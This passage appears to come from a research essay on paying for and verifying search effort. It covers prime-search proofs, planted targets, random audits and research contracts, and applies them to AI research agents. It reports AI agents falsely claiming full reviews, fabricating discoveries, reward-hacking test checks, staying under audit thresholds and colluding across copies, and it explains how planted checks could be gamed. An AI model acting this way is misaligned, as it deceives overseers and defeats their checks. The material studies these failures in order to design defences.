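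The weakness is that some numbers become 1 after being multiplied by themselves very few times. The simplest is −1, whose square is 1. In the example above, a dishonest volunteer can claim that the chain ends at −88 instead of 88 and give the halfway value as −16. The remainders after dividing by 101 are then 13 and 85. With r = 3, the combined claim starts at 74 and ends at 80. Squaring 74 twice gives 22 and then 80, so the checker accepts a false result because the two changes of sign cancel out.

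This works whenever r is odd. If r is even, the claim remains false, but the volunteer can try the same trick at the next halving. Over a full series of halvings, the attack fails only if every r is even. PrimeGrid's searches include Proth numbers, which have the form k × 2^n + 1. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that for these numbers the attack has about a 1 in n chance of failing, and n can be in the tens of millions.

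The attack starts from the correct intermediate values and changes their signs, so the volunteer still has to do all the squarings. It lets a hoarder hide a real prime, but it doesn't help a quitter. The existing proof may be good enough for a project whose main concerns are laziness and faulty hardware.

Hoffmann and colleagues also give a sound certificate for Proth numbers. It rules out the one test result that would show the number is prime, which is easier than proving the exact result. For the largest known Proth prime at the time, repeating the test would take 31,172,165 multiplications. The certificate takes 13,188 extra multiplications to produce and 10,046 to check, and its file is 102 MB instead of 98 MB. A sound certificate for Mersenne numbers is still an open problem, so GIMPS cannot simply adopt this one.

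They concentrate on nulls because catching false discoveries already takes little computation. Primes are so rare that a project can retest every claimed one. GIMPS confirmed its 2024 discovery with four different programs on several kinds of hardware, in about a week. Repeating every null would nearly double the computation for the whole search. In the incentive model, a project like this can easily bring q, the chance of catching a fabricated discovery, close to 1. Raising a, the chance of catching an unearned null, takes much more computation.

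### How planting changes the reward gap

Planted targets can also narrow the gap that the incentive model requires between the reward for a discovery, R1, and the reward for a null, R0. Suppose again that one search in ten has something to find. If the developer hides a target in 40% of the empty ones, the share with something to find becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

If an agent that does the work finds planted and real targets alike 80% of the time and earns R1 for either, then with a cost of 1, the smallest gap that makes searching worthwhile falls from 12.5 to 1/(0.46 × 0.8), or about 2.7. The table shows the effect of planting more or fewer targets. Its last column gives the smallest workable sum of the reward for a discovery and the penalty for a fabrication when a check catches half of all fabrications.

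| Empty tasks with a planted target | Tasks with something to find (π) | Smallest gap, R1 − R0 | Smallest R1 + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

In the original example, where R1 was 15, there was no penalty and half of all fabrications were caught, no value of R0 made both searching and honesty worthwhile. With targets planted in 40% of the empty tasks, any R0 between 7.5 and about 12.3 makes both worthwhile.

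With ringers, a project can pay the same for a null as for a discovery and still get an honest search. Every task contains planted targets that a participant who does all the work always finds, so the supervisor catches everyone who quits immediately (a = 1). The reward for a discovery, R1, can then equal the reward for a null, R0, as long as the loss from being caught, R0 + F0, is at least as large as the cost of the work.

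Planting also gives GRPO more to learn from. A group in which every attempt reports a null has no effect on training. If the task contains a planted target, attempts that search will often find it and attempts that quit will not, so training favours searching. Planting targets in 40% of the empty tasks raises the share of tasks where this can happen from 10% to 46%. Planting has no effect if every attempt in the group quits. It also does not test whether an agent will invent a discovery when there is nothing to find, so the developer still needs tasks with known null answers.

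### Planted faults and effects in AI research

Code review is probably the closest match to a key search, since the files form a finite set and the developer can plant defects in them. But even a careful reviewer can miss a defect, whereas trying every key is certain to find every ringer. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents that touched every file found 67.6% of the planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review found 41.8%.

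Suppose a developer plants ten defects and agents find each one independently at these rates. A rule that rewards only agents that find all ten would reject 98% of those that had touched every file. If six are enough, 81% of these agents pass, but so do 20% of those that made false claims. In practice, some defects are harder to find and some agents are better reviewers, so the two groups' scores would probably overlap more. A developer can use planted defects to estimate coverage across many reviews, but a single missed defect is weak evidence that an agent quit early.

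The share of planted faults that an agent finds also helps a reader interpret a null result. If an agent finds eight of ten planted faults and reports no others, the reader can roughly estimate how likely it was to find a real fault of the same kind. A record of tool calls isn't enough for this estimate, because it shows only which files the agent opened.

For data analysis, the developer can plant an effect in the data. Gunsilius and colleagues did something similar with their simulated employment programme. A developer could also rerun the code behind an agent's null result on a copy of the data with an effect added. The agent never sees this copy, so it cannot recognise the planted effect. This would show whether the analysis could have found an effect of that size, but not whether the agent had considered enough other analyses.

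Recognition is a more serious problem when the agent does see the planted case. Golle and Mironov use a one-way function to hide their targets, and nothing comparable hides a fault in a program. If a language model writes the planted faults, they may share a style. An agent that learns this style could look only for those faults and collect the full reward without doing the rest of the search. Szajda and colleagues require that targets stay hidden however many tasks a participant completes. This condition is especially hard to meet here, because an agent in training may attempt thousands of tasks.

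Their method for optimisation problems suggests a partial remedy. A developer could take real faults that earlier reviewers found and confirmed, and put them back into the code, so that the planted faults would not look artificial. But if the faults and their repairs are public, the model may have memorised them during training.

Certificates are harder to carry over to research agents. Pietrzak's proof depends on the arithmetic of repeated squaring, which lets two claims about long chains be merged into one claim about a shorter chain. Ordinary research code has no such shortcut. General cryptographic proofs of computation exist, but Goodrich judged them too computationally demanding for volunteer computing. A developer can usually ask instead for a log that another computer can re-run, with the code, data and random seeds. Checking the whole log takes about as much computation as producing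 it, apart from the agent's own reasoning, so this resembles the old double-check at GIMPS more than the new proof.

An exact re-run also doesn't show whether the agent ran the right experiment. Anderson made a similar point about SETI@home, where ringers could verify that a computer had done its work but not that its answer was correct. Giving the task to a second agent may not help much if both run the same model. They could take the same shortcut without communicating, and their matching reports would pass the comparison, as those of two colluding volunteers would.

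All of these methods work best when someone can list what there is to search. A key search has a fixed number of keys, and GIMPS has a list of exponents. Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to design a detector for shifts in data, and it had no list of possible detectors. A developer could have planted a shift that a known method detects, to see whether the agent would try that method. But the agent claimed that no suitable detector could exist, and it could not have covered 90% of the possible designs because their number is unlimited.

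## Spot checks and bonuses for verified reports

Ordinary research has no counterpart to the proof that GIMPS uses, so a supervisor who wants to know whether an agent did the work has to inspect it. Most supervisors have the resources to do this for only some reports. The number they need to inspect depends on what a dishonest agent stands to lose and on what the inspection covers.

### Rewards and fines in outsourced computing

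Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, studied a "boss" who pays contractors to run calculations. A contractor receives a reward r for each result. If the boss finds that the result is wrong, the contractor gets nothing and pays a fine f. Let p be the chance that the boss catches a contractor who skips the work. Cheating then earns at most r(1 − p) − fp on average, and it stops being profitable when

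f / r ≥ (1 − p) / p.

If the boss checks one result in ten and a cheat's result is always wrong, the fine has to be nine times the reward.

But a cheat can also guess the answer. If the boss checks a share t of the results and a guess is right with probability g, the chance of catching a cheat is p = t(1 − g). Belenkiy and colleagues give the example of a contractor who is asked whether a radio recording contains signs of alien life and can answer "no" without looking. If "no" is right nine times in ten, checking one result in ten catches only one cheat in a hundred, and the fine has to be 99 times the reward. The boss hires only contractors with enough credit to pay the fine, so a fine that large would shut out many honest ones.

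Their remedy is to ask for evidence of the calculation. The contractor records every intermediate result and condenses the record into a hash, a short string that changes unpredictably if any part of the record changes. A contractor who skips the work has almost no chance of producing the right hash, so g falls almost to zero. The fine can then go back to nine times the reward, however predictable the answer is. The residues that GIMPS requires work in much the same way.

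A boss can also leave the checking to other contractors. Golle and Stubblebine's *Distributed Computing with Payout* combines rules for assigning tasks, verifying results and paying participants. Szajda, Lawson and Owen's *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* describes how the assignment works. Each task goes to one participant, and after each assignment it goes to another participant with probability s. The average number of copies is 1/(1 − s), and the chance that a participant holding one copy shares the task with someone else is 1 − (1 − s)². Catching half of all cheats takes 1.41 copies per task on average, compared with 2 if every task goes out twice.

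The more copies of a task a cheat controls, the more likely they are to be caught cheating on it. As Szajda and colleagues point out, a cheat with many accounts will therefore cheat only on tasks of which they hold a single copy, which wastes the extra protection on the others. For null results, the supervisor would also have to compare hashes, because two participants who skip the work can both answer "nothing found".

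### What a true null reveals about effort

A research agent seldom runs a fixed calculation, so a supervisor might prefer to check whether its conclusion is true. Suppose again that one search in ten has something to find, and that real work finds it four times in five. A worker is right in the 90% of searches where there is nothing to find and in the 8% where it finds what is there, so its reports are right 98% of the time. A quitter who always reports a null is right 90% of the time.

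Quitters report a false null in 10% of searches and workers in 2%, so a false null is fairly good evidence of quitting. True nulls don't help tell the two apart, because both report one in 90% of searches. A supervisor who checks 50 reports from each agent and dismisses any agent with three or more errors will catch 89% of the quitters but also dismiss 8% of the honest workers.

A verification bonus runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the supervisor checks a share t of all reports and pays a bonus V for each one that proves true. Working raises the chance of passing a check from 90% to 98%, so it is worthwhile when

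0.08 × tV ≥ c.

The bonus must therefore average 12.5 times the cost of the work, the same gap required when rewarding discoveries. If the supervisor checks one report in ten, each bonus has to be 125 times the cost. Quitters collect an average of 11.25 times the cost of the work they skipped.

No other payment based only on the report and the truth can avoid this. A quitter can always submit the report that a worker would submit after finding nothing. The two then earn the same unless the worker finds something, which happens with probability πd. The payment for a true discovery must therefore exceed the payment for a false null by at least c/(πd), or 12.5c here.

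Asking for a probability instead of a verdict does not help. Suppose the supervisor pays according to the Brier score. A quitter who honestly reports a 10% chance that there is something to find has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A worker reports 100% after finding something, with no error, and about 2.2% after finding nothing, with an expected error of 0.021. The worker's average error is about 0.02, so the work improves the score by only 0.07. To make the work worthwhile, each point of the score would have to be worth about 14 times the cost of the work.

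The Brier score rewards honesty, even from a quitter that honestly reports knowing nothing. A scoring rule meant to reward effort should pay as little as possible for repeating the prior odds. With these numbers, it would pay 12.5c for a correct claim that something is there, 1.39c for a correct null and nothing for an error. A quitter then expects 1.25c whichever claim it makes, while a worker expects 2.25c, just enough to cover the extra cost. The largest payment is unchanged, but the supervisor's average payment to an honest worker falls from 12.25c to 2.25c. However, the supervisor has to know the odds in advance, and an agent that can tell which tasks are more promising could profit from guessing.

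Checking whether nulls are true helps deter fabrication. Unlike a flat reward for nulls, a bonus for true nulls does not make quitting more attractive, because workers and quitters earn it equally often. In the original example, with a reward of 15 for discoveries, no penalty and a check that caught half of all fabrications, no flat reward for nulls could make both searching and honesty worthwhile. A bonus of 8.5 for each true null can, since honest work then earns 7.85 on average, compared with 7.65 for quitting and 7.50 for fabricating. But to confirm a null, the supervisor usually needs a more thorough search than the agent's own.

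### Checking the work instead of the conclusion

Suppose an agent that fails a check loses a stake S, made up of the lost reward and any fine. If the check fails a quitter with probability a and an honest worker with probability e, working is worthwhile when

t(a − e)S ≥ c.

The table shows the smallest share of reports that the supervisor has to check if the stake is 25 times the cost of the work. The error rates in the last two rows are illustrative.

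| What the supervisor checks | Quitters who fail | Workers who fail | Smallest share to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion is true | 10% | 2% | 50% |
| Whether a second, equally good search contradicts it | 8% | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| Whether a re-run reproduces the work, without errors | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Whether the record shows real work, with few errors | 90% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Whether the record shows real work, with many errors | 60% | 20% | 10% |

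A supervisor who checks the work needs far fewer checks than one who checks the conclusion, even if the checks of the work are fairly unreliable and the checks of the conclusion are perfect. A re-run may take as much computing as the original, but re-running 4% of experiments adds only 4% to the total. The supervisor still needs to check some conclusions, in case the agent ran the wrong experiment.

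False alarms force the supervisor to check more reports and take money from honest workers. In the last row, an honest worker fails a check on one report in 50 and loses 25c each time, which averages half the cost of the work per report. The supervisor has to raise the basic pay by that much to keep honest workers from leaving. Checking whether conclusions are true also penalises honest workers, who lose an average of 0.25c because they sometimes miss what is there.

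Some peer-grading systems, in which students mark one another's assignments, check both the conclusion and the work behind it. In *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a teaching assistant marks a randomly chosen assignment, then uses a separate rubric to grade the reviews that students wrote about it. A student who guessed the right mark can still score badly if the review is poor.

### Paying for agreement

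Teachers could save even this effort by paying students when their marks agree. If everyone else reads the essays, a student's best chance of agreeing is to read them too. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why this can fail. Students can also judge an essay at a glance, for example by its length or grammatical mistakes, and if they all mark by length, their marks will agree without anyone reading the essays.

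There is a proof that no payment rule based only on students' reports about essays can guarantee that honest reading pays best, unless the rule's designer knows in advance how the students' observations are distributed. Search agents can agree on "nothing found" even more easily than students can agree on essay length, because the agents don't have to look at the task.

Belenkiy and colleagues found the same trap when a boss gives two contractors the same task and checks only if their answers differ. They propose a bounty for a contractor whose work exposes the other's wrong answer. But if the easy answer is a null, a contractor who does the work can expose one who doesn't only by finding something. With the usual odds that happens 8% of the time, so the bounty has to be 12.5 times the cost of the work. If both must also submit hashes, the contractor who does the work exposes the cheat every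 time, and a bounty equal to the cost of the work is enough.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. If a teaching assistant has also marked the essay, the student's pay depends on agreement with that mark. Otherwise the student gets a fixed amount, whatever the other students say. The smallest checking rate that makes reading worthwhile is

c / (average pay in a check after reading − average pay in a check after using the best shortcut).

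Suppose there are two possible marks, and a student who agrees with the assistant in a check earns a bonus worth 10 times the effort of reading. Students who read agree 90% of the time, and those who mark by length agree half the time. Reading therefore raises the average bonus per check by 4 times the effort it takes, so the assistant has to check a quarter of the marks to make up for that effort.

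Now suppose the teacher pays the 10 for agreeing with another student instead of as a fixed amount. If the rest of the class goes by length, a student who starts reading agrees with them only half the time, so the checking rate has to reach 67% before this student gains by reading. When the rate is below 48%, a class that shares the shortcut earns more than a class in which everyone reads. Gao and colleagues prove that adding payments for agreement never lowers the necessary checking rate for any of the established schemes they examined. They also report that a grading system built on the simpler scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

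### Which reports to check more often

In that scheme, the checking rate is the same for every report. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, let it depend on the mark that a student gives. In their model, each assignment deserves one of two marks, and a student earns R only if the assistant checks the report and agrees with it. Let A be the more common mark and B the rarer one. The best checking rates are

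x_A = (c/R) / (P(B|B) − P(B)) and x_B = (c/R) / (P(A|A) − P(A)).

P(B) is the chance that a careful reader gives mark B, and P(B|B) is the chance that a second careful reader also gives B if the first one did. The rarer mark has a higher checking rate. If 80% of assignments deserve A, readers are right 90% of the time and R is 25 times the cost of reading, the formulas give checking rates of 10% for A and 29% for B. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to mark 18% of the assignments, compared with 50% if the checking rate must be the same for both marks.

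Here a student earns nothing without a check, so checking the easy answer, A, less often lowers the pay of students who always give it. The same reasoning applies to nulls. If the supervisor pays 25c for each report that a check confirms, and the odds are the same as before, it has to check half of the claimed discoveries but only 5.6% of the nulls. It then checks 9% of an honest agent's reports, whereas a uniform rate would have to be 50%. The average payments are 12.5c for a true discovery and 1.39c for a true null, the same as under the scoring rule for effort.

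The result reverses if agents can only lose from a check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that must say how much each part of its input influenced its answer. A verifier tests some of these claims by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changes, then penalizes the model by the squared error. If the verifier checks only the parts the model calls most important, a model that calls every part unimportant faces no checks and no penalty.

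Even an honest model loses from being checked, because the verifier's estimate is noisy. If a part changes the answer half the time and the verifier tests it three times, a perfectly accurate claim loses 0.083 on average. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a bonus for each claim of influence that the verifier checks, but in theory this rewards the model for exaggerating the influence of irrelevant parts. To prevent this, they reserve some checks for parts chosen regardless of the report. When they explained the payments to five commercial models, the models almost always chose the honest report if the checks were independent of their claims, and the empty report if the checks depended on them.

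Research agents usually receive a reward by default and lose it if they fail a check, so if a supervisor checks only discoveries, agents can safely report nulls without doing the work. How often to check each kind of report depends on the rewards and penalties. In the earlier example, the rewards are 5 for a discovery and 3 for a null, and the penalties are 1 and 2. If a check always reveals whether the agent did the work, honest work is the agent's best choice when the supervisor checks about 47% of discoveries and 17% of nulls. Nulls still account for four-fifths of all checks because they are so common. If unearned nulls are much harder to detect, the supervisor should check nulls at a higher rate than discoveries. For example, if a check exposes only one in three unearned nulls, the supervisor has to check half of all nulls.

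### Random audits in the training of AI models

Random audits are still rare in AI training. The few experiments, all from 2026, used fairly small models and checked the quality of answers, not whether an agent had really searched before reporting a null result.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train models of one to two billion parameters with different reward models, none of which could verify facts. One reward model rewarded confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

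The researchers then audited random answers from a model trained on the first grader's scores. An audit replaced the grader's score with one from two stronger reward models, and deducted a penalty if the grader's score had been much too high. They varied the audit rate and the penalty but kept their product constant. Under a standard economic model of deterrence, this should make no difference, but frequent audits worked better. With audits of 20% of answers, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and penalties ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to the rare, very large penalties, which let a few answers dominate each training update.

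GRPO has the opposite problem, because dividing by σ limits the effect of a penalty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a group of 16, the advantage of a caught attempt cannot fall below −3.75, so a developer cannot make up for rare checks with heavier penalties.

Researchers trained models on programming tasks with tests that the models could cheat, and used a stronger check on about a third of the attempts that passed. At the start, about a quarter of all attempts were cheats. When the researchers checked passing attempts at random, cheating rose to between 46% and 56%. When they checked the groups with the fewest passing attempts first, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, with roughly half as many checks. GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when few others in the group succeed, so catching a cheat in such a group has the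 largest effect on training. The same applies to a false claim of discovery in a group that otherwise reports null results.

The penalty also had to give a cheat a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If all the passing attempts in a group are cheats and the developer scores them as failures, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. In one run, a penalty a tenth as large also stopped the cheating, which fits the earlier finding that the size of a penalty often makes no difference in GRPO.

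Checking the work behind a null matters even more with GRPO. If there is nothing to find, checking only whether the null is true passes every null in the group, so the group has no effect on training. Checking the work can separate attempts that searched from those that quit early. Suppose all eight attempts report a null, four of them without searching, and the check catches one quitter. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The three uncaught quitters benefit, but the advantages sum to −1.51 for the four quitters and +1.51 for the four workers. With random checks, training favours work on average as long as quitters fail the checks more often than workers do.

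The evidence on random and targeted audits is mixed. Wang and colleagues audited answers on which two reward models disagreed, and found this no more efficient per audit than choosing at random. They also saw a weak sign that the model had learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered an audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, randomises its audits because an agent could work around predictable ones. Li and colleagues got much better results from targeting, perhaps because their rule depended on the results of the whole group of attempts, which no single attempt controls. In a simpler experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), random checks on a quarter of accepted answers reduced cheating by a half-billion-parameter model.

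If the auditor is also a trained model, it needs a reason to keep checking. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the auditor earns G for catching a bad answer, pays k for each audit and loses w for a false alarm. Auditing is worthwhile only while the share of good answers is below

(G − k) / (G + w).

With G = 1, k = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the auditor stops gaining from checking once 75% of answers are good. This threshold does not depend on the penalty for bad answers, so in equilibrium a heavier penalty reduces how often the auditor checks, but not how often the other model misbehaves.

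Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid this by adjusting both models' rewards during training. In a single run with a 7B coding model, the share of wrong programs submitted fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a different set of problems, the model also submitted fewer wrong programs, but it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than a model trained with a fixed reward. When they trained a model without an auditor and rewarded it for abstaining, it abstained on almost everything.

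An auditor of mostly honest agents has the same problem as the agents, because it too will rarely find what it is searching for. A developer could plant faulty reports among the real ones to keep the auditor checking.

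## Research contracts that pay through failure

Spot checks and bonuses apply to one finished report at a time, but a research project usually takes many attempts, and each failure makes the next attempt look less promising. Economists study how to pay for such a project when the funder can't tell whether it is failing because the idea is bad or because nobody is working on it. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) presents a version of the common model. Their 2013 slides give the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. At the start, nobody knows whether the firm can reach that target in the time available.

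### Beliefs that fall with each failure

In the model, a project is either good or bad. In each period, the agent either works, at a cost of c, or secretly does nothing. Work succeeds with probability d if the project is good and never succeeds if it is bad. Both sides can see a success, which ends the project, but the funder can't tell an honest failure from an idle period.

If the project is good with probability π at the start, then after n periods of failed work the probability is

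π(1 − d)ⁿ / [π(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − π].

Suppose π and d are both 0.5 and c is 1. The smallest bonus that covers the cost of working one more period is c divided by the current chance of success, which is also the smallest gap between R1 and R0 in the one-period incentive model.

| Period | Chance that the project is good | Chance that work succeeds in this period | Smallest bonus that covers the work |
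|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 33% | 16.7% | 6 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 4 | 11% | 5.6% | 18 |

If a discovery is worth 12 to the funder, the first three periods are worth their cost but the fourth is not, so the agent should stop after three honest failures and report a null result.

### Why rising bonuses make the agent wait

Bonuses of 4, 6 and 10 for success in three successive periods are each just enough to cover the cost of the agent's work, but only if it has worked in every earlier period. An agent that idles learns nothing, so it still believes that the project has a 50% chance of being good. If it idles for two periods and works in the third, it has a 25% chance of earning 10, which gives an average profit of 1.5 after the cost of the work. An agent that works honestly throughout makes no profit on average. The funder cannot distinguish two idle periods from two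 periods of honest work that failed.

An agent that can hide a success has a second reason to wait. If it succeeds in the first period, it can withhold the result until the third and collect 10 instead of 4.

If money now and money later are worth the same, the funder has to pay 10 for a success in any of the three periods. The agent then makes an average profit of 2 if it works throughout, and skipping a period doesn't raise it. If the agent values a payment one period later at only δ times as much, the bonuses can rise slowly. The last one is still c/(π_t d), where π_t is the current chance that the project is good, and each earlier one is

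b_t = (1 − δ) × c/(π_t d) + δ × b_{t+1}.

With δ at 0.9, the bonuses are 9.04, 9.60 and 10. Because b_t is always larger than δ × b_{t+1}, an agent that has succeeded would lose by waiting for the next bonus, so it has no reason to hide its success.

### Deadlines, fees and penalties

Every earlier bonus depends on the final one, so a longer project raises the bonus for success in every period, and a deadline keeps the bonuses down. Suppose again that a discovery is worth 12, there is no discounting, and the funder can pay the agent but never charge it. The funder's average profit is 2.00 with one period of work at a bonus of 4, 2.25 with two periods at a bonus of 6, and 0.88 with three periods at a bonus of 10. The funder does best to stop after two periods, even though the third is worth the cost of the work.

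If the funder can charge the agent, it can recover the extra pay with an entry fee of 2. It could instead pay an advance of 8 and take back 10 if the agent hasn't succeeded by the end of the third period. Both contracts leave the agent with 8 after a success and −2 after a failure, before the cost of the work. Halac and colleagues compare the second kind to book contracts, in which the author has to return an advance if the manuscript doesn't arrive on time.

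Their full model adds the problem that agents know their own ability and the funder does not. The best contracts let able agents work as long as is efficient but usually stop less able ones too early. The bonus formula above is for the less able agent when the able one should work longer. Halac and colleagues point out in *Clarifications for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* (2017) that the formula also assumes the funder hires less able agents at all.

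If the funder can see the agent's effort, it can pay c for every period of work. The agent then earns the same from a failure as from a success and has no reason to stop early.

When effort is hidden, these contracts make the search worthwhile by paying much more for a success, not by rewarding null results. They rely on the assumption that nobody can fake a success. With payments of 8 for a success and −2 otherwise, an agent that has failed three times would gain 10 by fabricating a discovery. In the incentive model, if a check catches half of all fabrications, the penalty for being caught must be at least 12 to deter this.

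In two other models, the funder also pays for failure or late success, but does so because the timing of the reward helps to separate agents of different skill. Less skilled agents fail more often. *Learning from Failures* (2020) finds that the funder should reward skilled agents for succeeding early and less skilled ones only at the very end of the experiments. *Optimal Contract for Experimentation and Production* (2017) finds that rewarding failure can be best when the experimentation period is short.

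### An experiment on tolerating early failure

In these models, the agent chooses only whether to work, but a researcher can also work hard on a familiar method and never try a new one. The economist Gustavo Manso showed in a 2011 model that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward success later. If pay depends on results from the start, a researcher who tries something new usually earns less at first. A fixed wage removes that penalty but gives the researcher no reason to search carefully.

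*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this idea in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the price and the drink's colour, sugar and lemon content from over six million combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and said the manager had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe and price.

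The researchers randomly assigned participants to five payment schemes. Profits were in experimental francs, each worth one US cent. The table shows how often participants chose a location other than the business district in the first ten periods, and how many finished at the school.

| Payment | Participants | Choices away from the business district | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
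| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits in the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs in compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Participants who earned nothing in the first ten periods still put effort into them. They spent longer on their decisions than participants on a fixed wage, and 82% kept careful records, compared with 55%. They also made the highest average profit over the whole game, at 111 francs per period, compared with 102 francs for the fixed wage and 96 francs for a half share of all profits.

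This last figure is surprising because a half share of all profits should encourage people to do whatever raises total profit, including exploring. Ederer and Manso found that risk-averse participants explored less under this scheme, and they suggest that some participants may have been too pessimistic about what exploring would turn up. Participants may also have taken the contract as a hint about the best strategy. To test this, the researchers showed a new group both contracts and assigned one by rolling a die. Of those who received the contract that paid only for the last ten periods, 69% still finished at the school.

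The threat of ending the game early removed most of the benefit of tolerating failure, and compensation restored part of it. The evidence for compensation is weaker than the table suggests, because the table's last column leaves out participants whose games ended early. When the researchers included them and compared locations after ten periods, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

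The compensation is the closest this experiment comes to rewarding a null result. It did not make failure attractive, because participants could make a profit of 800 francs without exploring, and the same profit in the second half would have earned them at least 400. But because every participant had something better to find, the experiment shows how pay affects searching, not whether people report honestly when there is nothing to find. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, which uses the first three payment schemes, was due to end in April 2026.

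### When the agent can hide a promising finding

In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) adds findings that only the agent sees. A scientist developing a drug might notice a promising microscope reading long before a trial shows that the drug works. In Li's main model, such a finding earns nothing by itself, but it proves that the project is good because only work on a good project can produce it. A success can also come from a bad project, though less often. Work on a project known to be bad isn't worth doing. The funder commits to a contract in advance and can't charge the agent.

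In Li's example, work costs 1 and the project is good with probability 0.75. In each period, work on a good project succeeds half the time and produces a finding one time in ten, while work on a bad project succeeds one time in ten. There is no discounting. An agent without a finding should work for three periods and then stop.

If the funder could see findings, it would pay 3.68 for a success in those periods but only 2 after a finding. An agent that knows the project is good has a 50% chance of success, so a bonus of 2 covers its costs. But if only the agent sees the finding, reporting it lowers the agent's bonus. An agent that makes a finding in the first period and hides it earns an average profit of 1.26 from the next two periods, compared with nothing if it reports the finding.

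Li proves that no contract serves the funder better than one that pays the same success bonus whether or not the agent has reported a finding. In the example, the best bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for the first three periods and 2 from then on. An agent without a finding stops when the bonus falls to 2, while an agent with one continues until it succeeds. The bonuses rise over the first three periods because an earlier finding is worth more to the agent, giving it more time to work for the higher bonuses with better odds. As those periods run out, this motive weakens, so the funder must offer a larger bonus to keep the agent working.

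Requiring proof of a finding makes no difference, because it stops an agent from inventing findings but not from hiding them. The result depends on findings being conclusive, although a fixed schedule is still nearly optimal if they are almost conclusive. If the agent can also hide a success and there is no discounting, the bonuses must not rise at all. Li proves that for any given length of the research stage, some schedule of this kind is optimal.

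The US National Institutes of Health has a similar system. It uses annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues, but generally sets each year's funding in advance. Scientists do delay results. Li cites a 1997 paper in which 19.8% of life-science faculty said they had held back publication for more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

### Paying for proof that a project is bad

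Li also considers evidence that a project is bad. This version is closer to null results, because the funder wants the agent to report and stop. If bad projects produce such evidence quickly, a period without news is a good sign. The funder can then pay nothing for a report and just enough for a success to cover the cost of the work. The agent has no reason to hide bad news, since further work wouldn't be worth its cost, and no reason to invent it.

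If a period without news is a bad sign, the falling beliefs that made agents wait return. Li shows that a payment for evidence of failure solves this, provided that the funder can verify the evidence. Suppose that work costs 1 and succeeds half the time on a good project and one time in ten on a bad one. On a bad project, it also has a 25% chance of producing proof that the project is bad. The funder pays 2 for a success and 3.56 for the proof, if it comes in a period without a success. Average earnings per period of work are then

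0.5 × 2 = 1 on a good project and

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 3.56 = 1 on a bad one.

The agent breaks even on both kinds of project, so its beliefs no longer affect its choice. It gains nothing by idling, hiding the proof or continuing to work after finding it, and the funder keeps the whole surplus. The agent earns more for the proof, which is a null result, than for a discovery. This works because an agent that did nothing would have no proof to show. An agent's statement that it tried and found nothing does not count as proof, even if it is true.

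### Experiments that succeed by chance

In the models discussed so far, every success is real. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that launch a new product feature if it passes a statistical test. An engineer knows more than the company about how good the feature might be and decides whether to run the test, which costs the engineer c and the company κ. The test is noisy, so a useless or harmful feature sometimes passes.

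A bonus for each launch can reward luck. At a common significance threshold, a feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time. If a test costs the engineer 1 unit, a bonus of more than 40 units makes it profitable to test features known to be useless.

The alternative is to give the engineer a fixed share of the long-run value of whatever the company launches, including any losses. Liu and colleagues set this share equal to the engineer's part of the total cost:

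share = c / (c + κ).

The engineer then receives that same fraction of the surplus, which is the expected value of launching minus both costs, so a test is profitable for the engineer exactly when it is worthwhile overall. The company is guaranteed κ/(c + κ) of what it could have earned knowing everything the engineer knew. If c = 1 and κ = 3, the engineer's share is 25%. A test with an expected value of 10 then has a surplus of 6, and the engineer gets 1.5 and the company 4.5.

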